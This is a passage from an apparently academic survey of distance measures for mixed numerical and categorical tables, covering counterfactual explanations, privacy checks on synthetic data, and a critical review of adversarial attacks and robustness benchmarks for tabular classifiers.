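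Forest distances also depend on the labels, as the value difference metric does. Trees split on features that help predict the label, so a forest trained to predict default gives little weight to features unrelated to default. An analyst without labels can shuffle each column separately and train the forest to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones. The distance then reflects how the features relate to one another.

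### The nearest record with a different decision

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the closest changed record x′ that gets the desired output. They measure closeness with a weighted l1 distance:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

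MAD_k, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median of the records' distances from the feature's median. An outlier, such as a single customer who earns 10 million dollars, barely affects it.

Minimising the l1 norm tends to give applicants advice to change few features. Suppose a linear model requires a gain of 1 point, and one MAD of income (20,000 dollars) adds 0.5 points while one MAD of age (12 years) adds 0.4. The smallest l1 change raises income by two MADs, or 40,000 dollars, and leaves age alone. The smallest l2 change raises income by 1.22 MADs, or 24,400 dollars, and age by 0.98 MADs, or nearly 12 years.

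Wachter's distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which doesn't work on one-hot columns. Unless a column is split exactly in half, more than half of its entries equal the median, so its MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) therefore uses the MAD only for numerical features and counts each changed category as 1. Other methods use Gower's distance, which van de Velden and colleagues describe as biased towards categorical features, so these methods tend to favour counterfactuals that change numerical features.

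These choices can completely change the advice. Suppose the lender rejects A, and any one of three changes would reverse the decision: earning 28,000 dollars more, being 13 years older, or having an account with provider Q. Using the lender's ranges and standard deviations from the section on scaling, the MADs above, and a distance of 1 for a new provider, the distances are:

| Scaling of the numbers | Income + $28,000 | Age + 13 years | Provider Q | Advice |
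|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1 | Earn more |
| Standardization | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1 | Wait |
| MAD | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1 | Switch provider |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. Under Hamming distance all three changes tie, so the advice would depend on how the software breaks ties.

This can happen with any two distances that rank some pair of changes differently, because a model might approve the applicant after either of those changes but no others. How often it happens depends on the model and the table, and it's less likely if the decision depends mostly on one feature.

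A method can avoid inventing a record by returning the nearest stored customer whom the lender approved. The choice of customer still depends on the distance, and if that customer is a hub, many different applicants could receive the same advice.

### The distance from synthetic to real records

Organizations that can't share records about real people sometimes release synthetic ones, generated by a model trained on the real table. A common privacy check measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, called the distance to closest record (DCR). A DCR of 0 means the synthetic record is an exact copy of a real one.

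Real people can resemble each other closely, so a small DCR isn't necessarily a sign of a leak. Testers therefore compare the training records with a holdout set of real records that the generator never used. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes counting how many synthetic records are closer to a training record than to a holdout record. If the two sets are the same size, a share near 50% is reassuring. The paper also warns against deleting exact copies of training records, since a record's absence from a large synthetic table could then reveal that it was in the training data.

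Studies use different distances, so their DCR values are not directly comparable. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the typical choice as l2 distance on the numerical features plus Hamming distance on the categorical ones. *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) uses l1 distance, and *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets* (2025) uses l2 distance after converting all features to scaled numbers.

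Yao and colleagues asked whether DCR detects leaks at all. They used a common pass-or-fail test that computes the distance from each synthetic and holdout record to its nearest training record. The synthetic data passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as the 5th percentile for the holdout records. They compared the result with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They scored most attacks by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect inference.

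They generated over 10,000 synthetic tables from three real datasets with three older generators. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed, even when they added two related tests. Yet attacks on unusual records often succeeded. They attacked all 1,000 training records for one combination, the BayNet generator and the Adult census data. Every synthetic table had passed, but the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200.

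The results were similar for two diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. All 20 synthetic tables passed. With access to the model itself, the attacker could in most cases identify more than 20% of the training records without wrongly flagging any other record. If a larger average DCR meant better privacy, it should correlate negatively with attack success. The four correlations were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03, none clearly negative, though each is based on only ten tables.

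The distance does not detect when a single rare value reveals that someone was in the training data. For example, only one person in the Adult data has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. When the training data for the generator CTGAN included this person's record, 92% of its synthetic tables contained that country, compared with none when the record was left out. Anyone who sees the value in a synthetic table can therefore infer that the person was in the training data.

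Adult has nine categorical features. A synthetic record that matches this person only on native country exposes them even though it is at Hamming distance 8, while a record that matches on everything except native country is at distance 1 and might describe many people. A percentile also hides rare leaks. In a synthetic table of 1,000 records, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th-smallest distance, so a few very close records hardly affect it.

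Yao and colleagues accept that DCR can detect severe failures, such as a generator that mostly copies its training data. It also takes much less computation than the attacks, which required training 1,000 additional generators for each target record in the main experiments. The attacks assume that the attacker has other data from the same population, so they may overstate the risk from an attacker without such data. DCR may be useful as a quick check for copying, but passing it is poor evidence that a table is safe to release.

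### Do good predictions show that a distance measures similarity?

TabR's success suggests that its learned distance might also be useful for explanations and privacy checks. The best evidence for this is which neighbours it finds. On the California data, an intermediate version of TabR placed about 77% of its weight on houses within 10 kilometres of the one it was pricing. On the weather data, it placed about 25% on records within 200 kilometres, even though the features didn't include coordinates. The version with standard attention placed 1% or less on nearby records in both datasets.

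The learned distance can therefore recover geographic closeness that nobody specified. But location strongly affects both house prices and weather, so grouping records by location helps a model predict them. The result doesn't show that the distance also reflects differences irrelevant to the prediction.

A distance can ignore all such differences and still give very accurate predictions. Suppose the lender has accurate estimates of every customer's default risk, and φ maps each customer to that risk multiplied by a large number. The close neighbours of a customer with a 12% risk then all have risks near 12%, so averaging their outcomes gives the right prediction. But a 25-year-old student and a 70-year-old retired homeowner are at distance 0 if both have a 12% risk. ModernNCA's training objective rewards accurate predictions, so it doesn't rule out such a map. Trained models may preserve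 more of the original differences, but we can't tell from their accuracy alone.

This distance would be useless for the other two purposes. If the lender approves customers with risks below 10%, the nearest approved record to the student could be a retired homeowner with a risk of 9.9%, which gives the student no usable advice. In a privacy check, a synthetic record that copied the student's details but changed the income enough to raise the risk to 20% would count as farther from the student than a stranger's record with a risk of 12.1%.

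As with the frequency codes discussed earlier, a model can predict well from inputs whose distances are arbitrary. Qu and colleagues number categories alphabetically and treat the codes as numbers, yet they report first place on eight benchmarks. This is possible because a flexible model can learn to undo a bad ordering.

High accuracy can also be misleading. On a dataset of Facebook comments, TabR beat its competitors by implausibly large margins. Gorishniy and colleagues then noticed that it often gave an abnormally large share of its weight to a single neighbour, and found that many records had near-copies in the training data. The neighbours were similar, but the accuracy depended on a faulty split between training and test data and wouldn't carry over to new posts without such copies.

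High accuracy on properly held-out customers shows that the learned neighbours help predict repayment for similar customers. Other uses need their own tests. To test privacy, the lender can run membership attacks on its synthetic data. To test explanations, it would have to find out whether applicants can act on the advice, which it can't learn from repayment records.

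## Convexity and the points between categories

Attacks such as PGD and many proofs of robustness use both records and the points between them, and rely on all these points forming a convex set.

PGD moves in small steps, so it needs a region where a small step from one allowed point can reach another allowed point. Convexity also ensures that there is a single nearest point to return to when a step leaves the region. Many proofs replace the model with a linear function that is never smaller than the model's output. A linear function's maximum over a convex region with flat faces occurs at a corner, and standard software can find it without checking every point.

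### Isolated corners

One-hot records do not form a convex set. With three categories, the valid codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of a triangle. With q categories, they are the corners of a simplex, the set of all lists of q non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The simplex for the lender's employment feature has five corners, and the one for its email feature has 20. All pairs of one point from each simplex form a product of simplices with 5 × 20 = 100 corners.

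Only the corners represent possible records. A point that is 0.6 "salaried" and 0.4 "retired" lies on the edge between two corners, so it cannot be a row of the table. Someone who works part-time after retiring must be recorded as one or the other. Different corners are also at least √2 apart in l2 distance, so a small step from one cannot reach another.

Researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on attacks that take small steps. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data, 13 of which adapt methods designed for images. Each of these must handle fractional categories unless it leaves the categorical features unchanged.

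### Rounding to the largest entry

The simplest approach is to run an image attack and then round the result. For each categorical feature, the tester sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. Suppose the original category is a and the attack has an l-infinity budget of ε. After the attack,

$$x'_a \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad x'_b \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other category } b$$

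If ε is below 0.5, the entry for a stays above 0.5 and every other entry stays below 0.5, so rounding always restores the original category. The same happens with an l1 budget below 1 or an l2 budget below about 0.71. In all three norms, the threshold is half the distance between two categories.

Before rounding, the model still receives altered numbers. Take a linear model in which each of the 20 email columns has a weight of size m. With ε = 0.4, the attack can move every column by 0.4 in the harmful direction and shift the output by 20 × 0.4 × m = 8m. A real change of provider moves one column down by 1 and another up by 1, so it shifts the output by at most 2m. The attack can therefore shift the output four times as much as any real change can, but rounding cancels it. A tester who doesn't round may call the model fragile because of inputs that can't exist, while one who rounds may call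 it robust without having tried any change of category.

Silva and colleagues measured how much rounding matters for one model, a CatBoost classifier that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They attacked 1,000 records with methods that need only the model's predictions, and counted how often the prediction changed. The rounded versions of the attacks also converted one numerical feature to whole numbers.

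| Attack | Without rounding | With rounding at the end |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |

Without rounding, HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. A2PM, an attack that Silva and colleagues set up with the table's categorical features and their combinations, changed 89.2% of predictions. The lower figures in the last column therefore don't show that the model is fairly safe.

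Discounting invalid records doesn't solve the problem either. Silva and colleagues give less weight to unrealistic records when they calculate a robustness score out of 100. In their worst-case scoring, the model got 73 against the unrounded attacks and 13 against the rounded attacks and A2PM. The first score is high because the unrounded attacks produced almost no records that counted, and Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake this for robustness.

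Rounding after every step can be even worse than rounding at the end. A step of 0.1 might move a customer from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and rounding would move them back, so the attack would make no progress. *CaFA* (2025) proposes an attack on neural networks, TabPGD, that avoids this problem. It keeps a running total of the gradient for each category and selects the category with the largest total, so the record has valid one-hot codes at every step. A record with valid codes may still be impossible, however. Mathov and colleagues note that their own projection makes each value legal but doesn't ensure that the values can occur together.

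### Cat-PGD

Another approach is to allow the points between categories during the search. The simplex relaxation replaces the q valid codes of a feature with the whole simplex:

$$\Delta=\Big\{p : p_j\ge 0 \text{ for every } j,\ \sum_{j=1}^{q}p_j=1\Big\}$$

This is the convex hull of the one-hot codes, the smallest convex set that contains them all. An earlier relaxation by Kireev and colleagues required only non-negative entries, so a customer could be fully salaried and fully retired at once.

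*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* uses the simplex relaxation in an attack called Cat-PGD. The attacker has a limited budget, and a cost matrix sets how much of it each change of category uses. The method sorts the values of each numerical feature into ten bins and treats the bins as categories.

Suppose a feature has the categories salaried, retired and student, in that order, and a customer has the code (1, 0, 0). Faking retirement costs 10 dollars, faking student status costs 5 dollars, and the attacker has 3 dollars. Cat-PGD repeats these steps:

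1. It adds a multiple of the loss gradient to the code. Suppose this gives (0.9, 0.7, 0.1), which sums to 1.7.
2. It projects each feature onto its simplex. To find the nearest point, it subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the amount so that the entries sum to 1. Here the amount is 0.3 and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0).
3. It projects the change onto a weighted l1 ball, in which the weights are the prices and the radius is the budget. Being 0.4 retired costs 0.4 × 10 = 4 dollars, which is too much. The nearest affordable point is (0.6, 0.3, 0), but this sums to only 0.9.
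4. It alternates between the two projections until the point satisfies both conditions.

Plain alternation can end at a point that satisfies both conditions but isn't the nearest such point. Cat-PGD therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which records what each projection removed and adds it back before the next projection onto the same set. In the example, the second and third rounds give (0.65, 0.3, 0) and (0.675, 0.3, 0), and later rounds approach (0.7, 0.3, 0), the nearest point that satisfies both. The experiments used 20 rounds for each gradient step.

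The resulting point is 30% retired, although an attacker with 3 dollars can't afford any real change. Training a model against such points defends against attacks that nobody can carry out.

### The relaxation gap

The worst point in the relaxed set can be much worse than the worst record. This difference is the relaxation gap. Let p₁ be the entry for salaried and p₂ the entry for retired, and suppose a model's score is

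$$f(p_1,p_2)=4p_1p_2$$

The score is 0 for a salaried customer, 0 for a retired one, and 1 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). If the lender's decision changes when the score exceeds 0.5, only the midpoint of these three points changes it.

An attack on the relaxed set would move to the midpoint and appear to succeed, but rounding its result to either category gives a score of 0. Although TabPGD evaluates the model only at valid codes, the gradient there can be equally misleading. At (1, 0), it predicts that switching to retired would raise the score by 4, when the real change is 0.

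A proof over the relaxed set is sound, meaning that it never certifies a vulnerable record as safe, because a score that stays below 0.5 everywhere in the simplex also stays below 0.5 at the corners. But the method can fail to certify a record that is safe. In this example, the score reaches 1 at the midpoint, so the method can't certify the customer even though no change of category would alter the decision.

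Attacks on the relaxed set can also miss real failures. Consider the score p₂ − 3p₁p₂, which is 0 for salaried and 1 for retired. Starting from salaried, the score first falls as p₂ grows, reaching −0.17 at p₂ = 0.1. An attack that follows the gradient therefore stays at salaried and misses that a complete switch to retired would succeed. Starting from several random points helps but doesn't guarantee that the attack will find the switch.

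Such scores are possible because ordinary training uses only the corners, so the data doesn't determine how a network behaves between them. A linear score has no gap if the attacker can change categories freely, since its maximum is at a corner, but a budget can create one. If switching to retired would raise the score by 1, the attacker with 3 dollars gains 0.3 in the relaxed problem and nothing in reality.

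### M-Attack

One way to narrow the gap is to treat the fractions as probabilities. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does this in an attack called M-Attack. The code (0.6, 0.4) then means a 60% chance of drawing a salaried customer and a 40% chance of drawing a retired one. The attack searches for probabilities that maximize the expected loss over these draws, while also adjusting the numerical features within an l1 ball.

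The expected loss is an average over records with whole categories, so it can't be higher than the loss of the worst of those records. If we use the score 4p₁p₂ as the loss, the model outputs 1 at the midpoint, but the expected score there is 0 because each whole category scores 0, so the false maximum disappears.

A random draw has no gradient, so M-Attack can use the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how close these numbers are to a one-hot code. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already applied the idea to other discrete data. At any temperature above zero, the model still receives fractional categories, so part of the gap returns. M-Attack therefore ends by drawing several records with whole categories and keeping the best.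 *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding counterfactual explanations, draws such records during the search and stops once one meets its conditions.

M-Attack also has to limit how many categories change. Counting the changes gives no useful gradient, so M-Attack instead sums −ln(p) over the features, where p is the probability of keeping the original category. For a feature with a 10% chance of changing, this term is 0.105, close to the expected number of changes, 0.1. For a 99% chance, it is 4.6, even though a feature can change at most once. The sum therefore discourages the attack from making any change certain.

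Another penalty discourages unusual combinations. Xu and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". Their Mix-Mahalanobis distance extends the Mahalanobis distance to mixed-type tables by calculating one covariance matrix for the numeric and one-hot columns together. Parents tend to be older, so the distance is meant to penalize a change to "parent" more heavily if age stays the same than if it rises too. But the distance depends only on the change, so an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old get the same penalty for the same change.

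The columns for each feature always sum to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. M-Attack keeps only the directions in which the data varies most. This removes the impossible directions, which would change those sums, but it can also remove directions in which real records vary very little. The distance then ignores changes that a full Mahalanobis distance would penalize most heavily.

Xu and colleagues tested M-Attack on small neural networks for three tasks: detecting payment fraud, predicting loan repayment and predicting clicks on advertisements. The tables had between 20 and 140 features. They compared M-Attack with attacks that change the numerical features first and then search for the best categories, either one feature at a time or across all combinations of a few influential features. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model and avoided a detector, which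 flagged records less likely than 90% of the clean ones.

M-Attack succeeded more often than the alternatives on the fraud and advertising data, while all the methods succeeded often on the loan data. The one-feature-at-a-time method was faster, but M-Attack's running time didn't grow with the number of categories it could change. Without the penalty, the altered records were clearly less likely than clean ones, according to an estimate of the data's distribution, but with a strong penalty most were about as likely.

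This is good evidence that changing numbers and categories together helps, at least for these networks. Xu and colleagues left tree-based models, which lenders often use, for later work. The detector tested only whether records were unusual, so the results don't show that the altered records were possible.

### Interpolated training data

Some methods for creating training data also assume that points between records are meaningful. SMOTE, which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, creates extra examples of a rare class. It picks a record from that class and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then places a new record at a random point on the line between them. Between defaulters aged 30 and 40, it might create one aged 34. If the 30-year-old is salaried and the 40-year-old is retired, the new record is 0.6 salaried and 0.4 retired.

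SMOTE-NC, the version of SMOTE for mixed-type data, interpolates only the numeric features. For each nominal feature, it uses the most common category among the nearest neighbours. This avoids fractional categories, but each category is chosen separately, so a new record can still combine values that don't belong together. For example, a 25-year-old student with mostly retired neighbours could produce a retired 30-year-old. Using the most common category also means that a rare one, such as a rare email provider, may never appear in the new records.

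SMOTE-NC needs a mixed distance to find neighbours. Its penalty for each mismatch on a nominal feature is the median of the numerical features' standard deviations in the rare class. If the lender's defaulters vary as much as its other customers, those standard deviations are 15 years and 30,000 dollars, and their median is 15,007.5. On unscaled data, a different email provider then counts as much as a difference of 15,007.5 dollars in income or 15,007.5 years in age. Standardizing the numerical features first would make the penalty about 1.

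Mixup, from 2017, blends both the inputs and the labels of two training records:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a salaried customer repaid and a retired one defaulted, the point halfway between them gets a label of 0.5 for default. This encourages the model's output to change steadily from one record to the other. If the target for the score 4p₁p₂ is 0 at both corners, mixup would also set it to 0 at the midpoint, which could reduce the relaxation gap.

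Fractional customers are less of a problem in training than in a robustness test. An analyst can drop them from the training data if they don't improve accuracy on real held-out records. In a robustness test, however, a wrong answer for a fractional customer counts as a model failure.

### Searching the corners directly

A tester can avoid fractional categories by trying real ones. The lender has only 100 combinations of employment type and email provider, so it can run PGD on age and income for each, and a relaxation would add little.

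The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changed features. In the earlier example of ten nominal features with ten categories each, 90 possible records differ from a given record in one feature, and about 14.9 million differ in five. At a millisecond per record, checking the latter would take about four hours for a single starting record.

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats evasion as a search through a graph. Each node is a record, and each edge is a change with a weight. Uniform-cost search visits records in order of total weight, so the first one it finds that evades the classifier also has the lowest total weight. A* search adds an estimate of the remaining weight to reach a solution sooner, and it still finds the lowest-weight solution as long as the estimate is never too high. Greedy best-first search uses only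 the estimate, which is often faster but doesn't guarantee the lowest-weight solution.

A simple greedy attack makes the most damaging single change, then the next, until the model errs or the budget runs out. It can miss changes that work only together. Suppose the model approves A only if A is both self-employed and a customer of provider Q, and neither change alone affects the score. The greedy attack then has no basis for choosing either one.

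*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) compares how much computation different attacks need. For n features with d categories each and at most ε changes, one greedy method needs on the order of nd + εd model evaluations, with nd used to find the most influential features and εd to choose their new categories. Trying every combination of categories for the chosen features takes about nd + d^ε. With 20 features, 1,103 categories each and five changes, the greedy method needs roughly 28,000 evaluations and the exhaustive one 1.6 × 10¹⁵. The paper's own attack, a forerunner of M-Attack for purely categorical data, takes a fixed number of gradient steps regardless of the number of categories, though each step needs more computation when the model has more input columns.

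Those sizes come from a real dataset of network attack reports. It is one of four datasets on which Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) tested a faster search called FEAT in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*. FEAT ranks the features by their gradients in a relaxed version of the problem and keeps the most influential ones. It then changes them one at a time, favouring features that have worked well so far but giving some priority to those it has rarely tried. FEAT uses the relaxation only to guide the search and checks its changes on actual categories.

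Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with a greedy search that combines each new change with every subset of the earlier ones, and with an attack that uses gradients to choose changes. The table gives the success rate and the average time per record.

| Data | Changes allowed | Thorough greedy search | Gradient choice | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews | 6 | 97%, 0.52 s | 78%, 0.15 s | 97%, 0.14 s |
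| Network attack reports | 5 | 80%, 136 s | 59%, 21.2 s | 92%, 0.28 s |
| Windows malware | 14 | 88%, 435 s | 67%, 3.51 s | 91%, 2.89 s |
| Health records | 6 | 84%, 482 s | 94%, 2.34 s | 94%, 0.35 s |

The greedy search was the slowest of these three methods on all four datasets, and on three of them it also succeeded less often than FEAT. Choosing changes from gradients alone worked well on the health records but much less well on the other datasets, so the reliability of gradients between categories seems to depend on the data and the model. FEAT isn't guaranteed to find the worst record either. None of these datasets combines categorical features with ordinary numerical ones.

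Search time matters most in adversarial training, which needs a new attack on every training record in every pass through the data. The graph search used in the Cat-PGD experiments takes 1 to 10 seconds per record, so one pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days if the searches ran one after another. The experiments therefore used Cat-PGD to train the networks and the graph search to test them. This meant that records with fractional category values could influence training but were never counted as successful attacks.

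## What counts as a small change to a record

A search that tries only real categories still needs a limit on how much it may change a record. For images, the usual limit is that people can't see the change. In a table, anyone who compares the altered record with the original can see even a one-dollar difference. But a loan officer normally sees only the application as submitted, and it doesn't look wrong if A claims an income of 52,000 dollars instead of 50,000.

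Dyrmishi and colleagues separate two properties that usually go together for images. Semantic preservation means the record keeps its meaning, so the right answer stays the same. Plausibility means the altered record looks realistic to a human observer or an expert. Changing an applicant from employed to unemployed, for example, is believable but changes the right decision. Adding a little income may leave the applicant's risk the same, yet look suspicious if the new figure doesn't fit the job or the declared expenses.

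### Seven properties

He and colleagues proposed seven properties that an imperceptible change to a record should have. Four of them have formulas. If δ is the change to the record, these are

$$\text{proximity}=\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \text{sparsity}=\text{number of features with }\delta_i\neq 0,$$

$$\text{deviation}=\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\sum_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{s_i}$$

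Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Sensitivity covers only numerical features. Its s_i is the standard deviation of feature i, so a change counts more in a feature that varies little. Lower values are better for all four measures.

Assessing the other three properties requires knowledge of the subject. Immutability means that features such as race stay fixed, feasibility means that values stay within realistic ranges, and feature interdependency means that related features change together. He et al. checked these partly through individual cases. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DeepFool changed the record of an 80-year-old with no prior offences to show an 18-year-old with 38. It also changed the defendant's race but left the age category at "greater than 45".

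Against a neural network trained on the Adult census data, DeepFool changed race in 10% of records and marital status in 17%. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack changed neither. He et al. don't credit these three attacks with respecting immutability, because nothing in their design protects immutable features. The budget of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD was too small to change a category.

### Four measures of one application

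The smallest change under one of the four formulas may not be the smallest under another. Suppose that among the lender's customers, age and income have a correlation of 0.6, 30% use provider P, 20% use Q, and provider choice is unrelated to age and income. The table compares three changes to record A, using min-max scaling and the l2 norm for proximity.

| Change to A | Proximity | Sparsity | Deviation | Sensitivity |
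|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years older, $15,000 less income | 0.11 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 12 years older, $24,000 more income | 0.21 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.60 |
| Provider P to Q | 1.41 | 1 | 2.89 | 0 |

The first change scores best on proximity. The second scores best on deviation; it is larger but follows the usual pattern of older customers earning more. The switch of provider scores best on sparsity and sensitivity, and its sensitivity would still be 0 if A also changed employment type. If the tester counts encoded columns instead of original features, the switch of provider alters two columns, so all three changes tie on sparsity.

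The measures also ranked attacks differently in He and colleagues' experiments. For logistic regression on German Credit, FGSM's changes had a smaller l2 distance than DeepFool's (0.58 against 0.64) but a higher sensitivity (1.12 against 0.98).

The study's reported deviations are hard to reconcile with the formula. On a diabetes dataset with eight numerical features, FGSM's changes against logistic regression had an average l2 length of 0.78 and an average deviation of 0.14. A Mahalanobis distance can't be smaller than the length of the change divided by the square root of the total variance. That minimum is 0.28 if the features are standardized, and at least 0.55 if they run from 0 to 1. The ranking of attacks by deviation is therefore doubtful.

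### TabAttackBench

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) applied the four measures on a larger scale. They ran five attacks on four models and 11 datasets, three of which (Adult, COMPAS and Electricity) mix numerical and categorical features. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps without PGD's random starting point. The models were logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, which use attention to relate features to each other. All numerical features ranged from 0 to 1, and all categorical features were one-hot encoded.

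According to the paper's summary for the Adult and COMPAS datasets, when FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool attacked the neural networks, including the transformers, they altered 72% to 99% of the numerical columns but 0% to 1% of the categorical columns. PGD altered about half of the categorical columns.

The range for numerical columns doesn't match the paper's more detailed results, which give 40% to 74% for DeepFool and show that C&W altered at most 2% of all columns on most models. On Adult, 2% is about two columns, a third of the six numerical ones.

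The figures for categorical columns are also easy to misread, because a column counts as altered if its value changes at all, even from 0 to 0.01. A real change of category alters exactly two columns. Adult has eight categorical features in 99 columns, so a valid record with all eight changed would differ in only 16 columns. PGD altered about 50, so most of these alterations can't belong to real changes of category.

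He et al. suggest that PGD's projection step helps it move through the discrete space of one-hot codes. The random starting point is a simpler explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. PGD begins by adding random noise to every column. If a column holds 0, clipping removes negative noise but leaves positive noise in place. The reverse is true for a column that holds 1. About half of the categorical columns would therefore differ from the original before the attack takes its first step.

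The near-zero figure for FGSM on the neural networks may also have a mechanical cause. FGSM moves every column with a non-zero gradient by the full budget, however small the gradient is, and clipping should cancel only about half of these moves. For logistic regression, FGSM did alter 40% to 52% of the categorical columns. The near-zero figure therefore suggests that little or no gradient reached those columns in the neural networks. If so, the attack did not test changes to categories, and the result is little evidence of whether the models would withstand them.

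### Distances larger than the budget allows

TabAttackBench states that its comparisons use a standard l-infinity budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so a change within this budget has an l2 length of at most 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. But for PGD against the ordinary neural network, the paper reports an average l2 length of 4.42. Several other results exceed the limits for their datasets. The table gives five examples, all under PGD.

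| Dataset and model, under PGD | Largest l2 distance at budget 0.3 | Reported l2 distance | Budget in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary network | 3.07 | 4.42 | 1 |
| COMPAS, FTTransformer | 2.28 | 3.14 | 1 |
| Breast cancer, FTTransformer | 1.64 | 2.11 | 1 |
| White wine quality, logistic regression | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Phoneme, logistic regression | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1 |

The appendix lists a separately tuned budget for each combination of attack, model and dataset, and in all five cases this budget is larger than 0.3. At least in these cases, the reported distances therefore seem to come from the tuned budgets rather than the common setting in the main text. The limit wasn't the same for all attacks and models, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

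Adult's budget of 1 also makes it possible to test the random-start explanation. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the average squared change in each categorical column after clipping is 1/6. Adult's 99 categorical columns alone would then produce an l2 distance of √(99/6), or about 4.1, which is most of the reported 4.42.

Even without this discrepancy, the comparison between attacks isn't quite fair. FGSM uses its whole budget on every record, even when a much smaller change would have changed the model's prediction, whereas DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that works. For the lender, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of almost 22 years in age and 60,000 dollars in income. He and colleagues conclude that l2 attacks preserve the data better than l-infinity attacks, but their results can't separate the effect of the norm from that of using the whole budget. A fairer test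 would give each l-infinity attack the smallest budget that succeeds on each record.

### The Mahalanobis outlier test

TabAttackBench also reports how many altered records are outliers. The test computes a Mahalanobis distance and flags the record if the distance exceeds

$$t=\sqrt{\chi^2_{\alpha,d}}$$

Here d is the number of columns and α is the share of records that would exceed t if the data followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The lender's table has 27 columns after encoding, so with α = 5% the threshold is √40.1, or about 6.3. These are the benchmark's outlier rates across the four models:

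| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20% to 46% | 14% to 34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22% to 51% | 6% to 9% |
| Electricity | 60% to 88% | 12% to 39% | 2% to 9% |

This agrees with *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, which found that the Adult records altered by FGSM visibly depart from the original distribution. The rates for C&W are puzzling, though, because the test flagged between 14% and 34% of the altered Adult records even though C&W moved them by an average l2 distance of at most 0.13, and by almost nothing for some models.

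The paper's formula measures the distance from the altered record to its original, but its explanation of the threshold refers to the distance from the centre of the data. If the test used the centre, many of the flagged records were probably outliers before the attack. The rates are hard to interpret unless we know how many unaltered records the same test flags.

That number can be high on one-hot columns, because they are far from Gaussian. For a single nominal feature, a record in a category with share p has a squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of

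$$\frac{1}{p}-1$$

Suppose ten of the lender's 20 email providers have a 2% share each. Using one of these providers adds 49 to a customer's squared distance, and other features can only increase the total, so every such customer is above the threshold of 40.1. The test therefore flags at least 20% of the lender's real customers, four times the intended 5%, even if their other features are ordinary. If an attack changes one of these customers' provider to one with a 30% share, the contribution from this feature falls from 49 to 2.3, and the altered record may pass a test that the genuine one failed.

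The test also requires inverting a covariance matrix that has no inverse, the problem that M-Attack had to avoid. Suppose an attack raises the column for an unused email provider from 0 to 0.3, so that the 20 provider columns sum to 1.3. One workaround, a pseudo-inverse, leaves out directions in which the data never varies, including the part of the change that makes the sum impossible. Another common workaround adds a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to every variance. That same part of the change then produces a distance of 67 from the original record, more than ten times the threshold. Whether the altered record counts as an outlier can therefore depend on which workaround the software uses.

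### Combining the measures into one score

TabAttackBench combines its four measures into an imperceptibility score, where lower is better. It uses the outlier rate for deviation and the share of altered columns for sparsity, compresses proximity and sensitivity with a logarithm, and takes the harmonic mean of the results. By this score, DeepFool gave the best balance between fooling the models and staying imperceptible.

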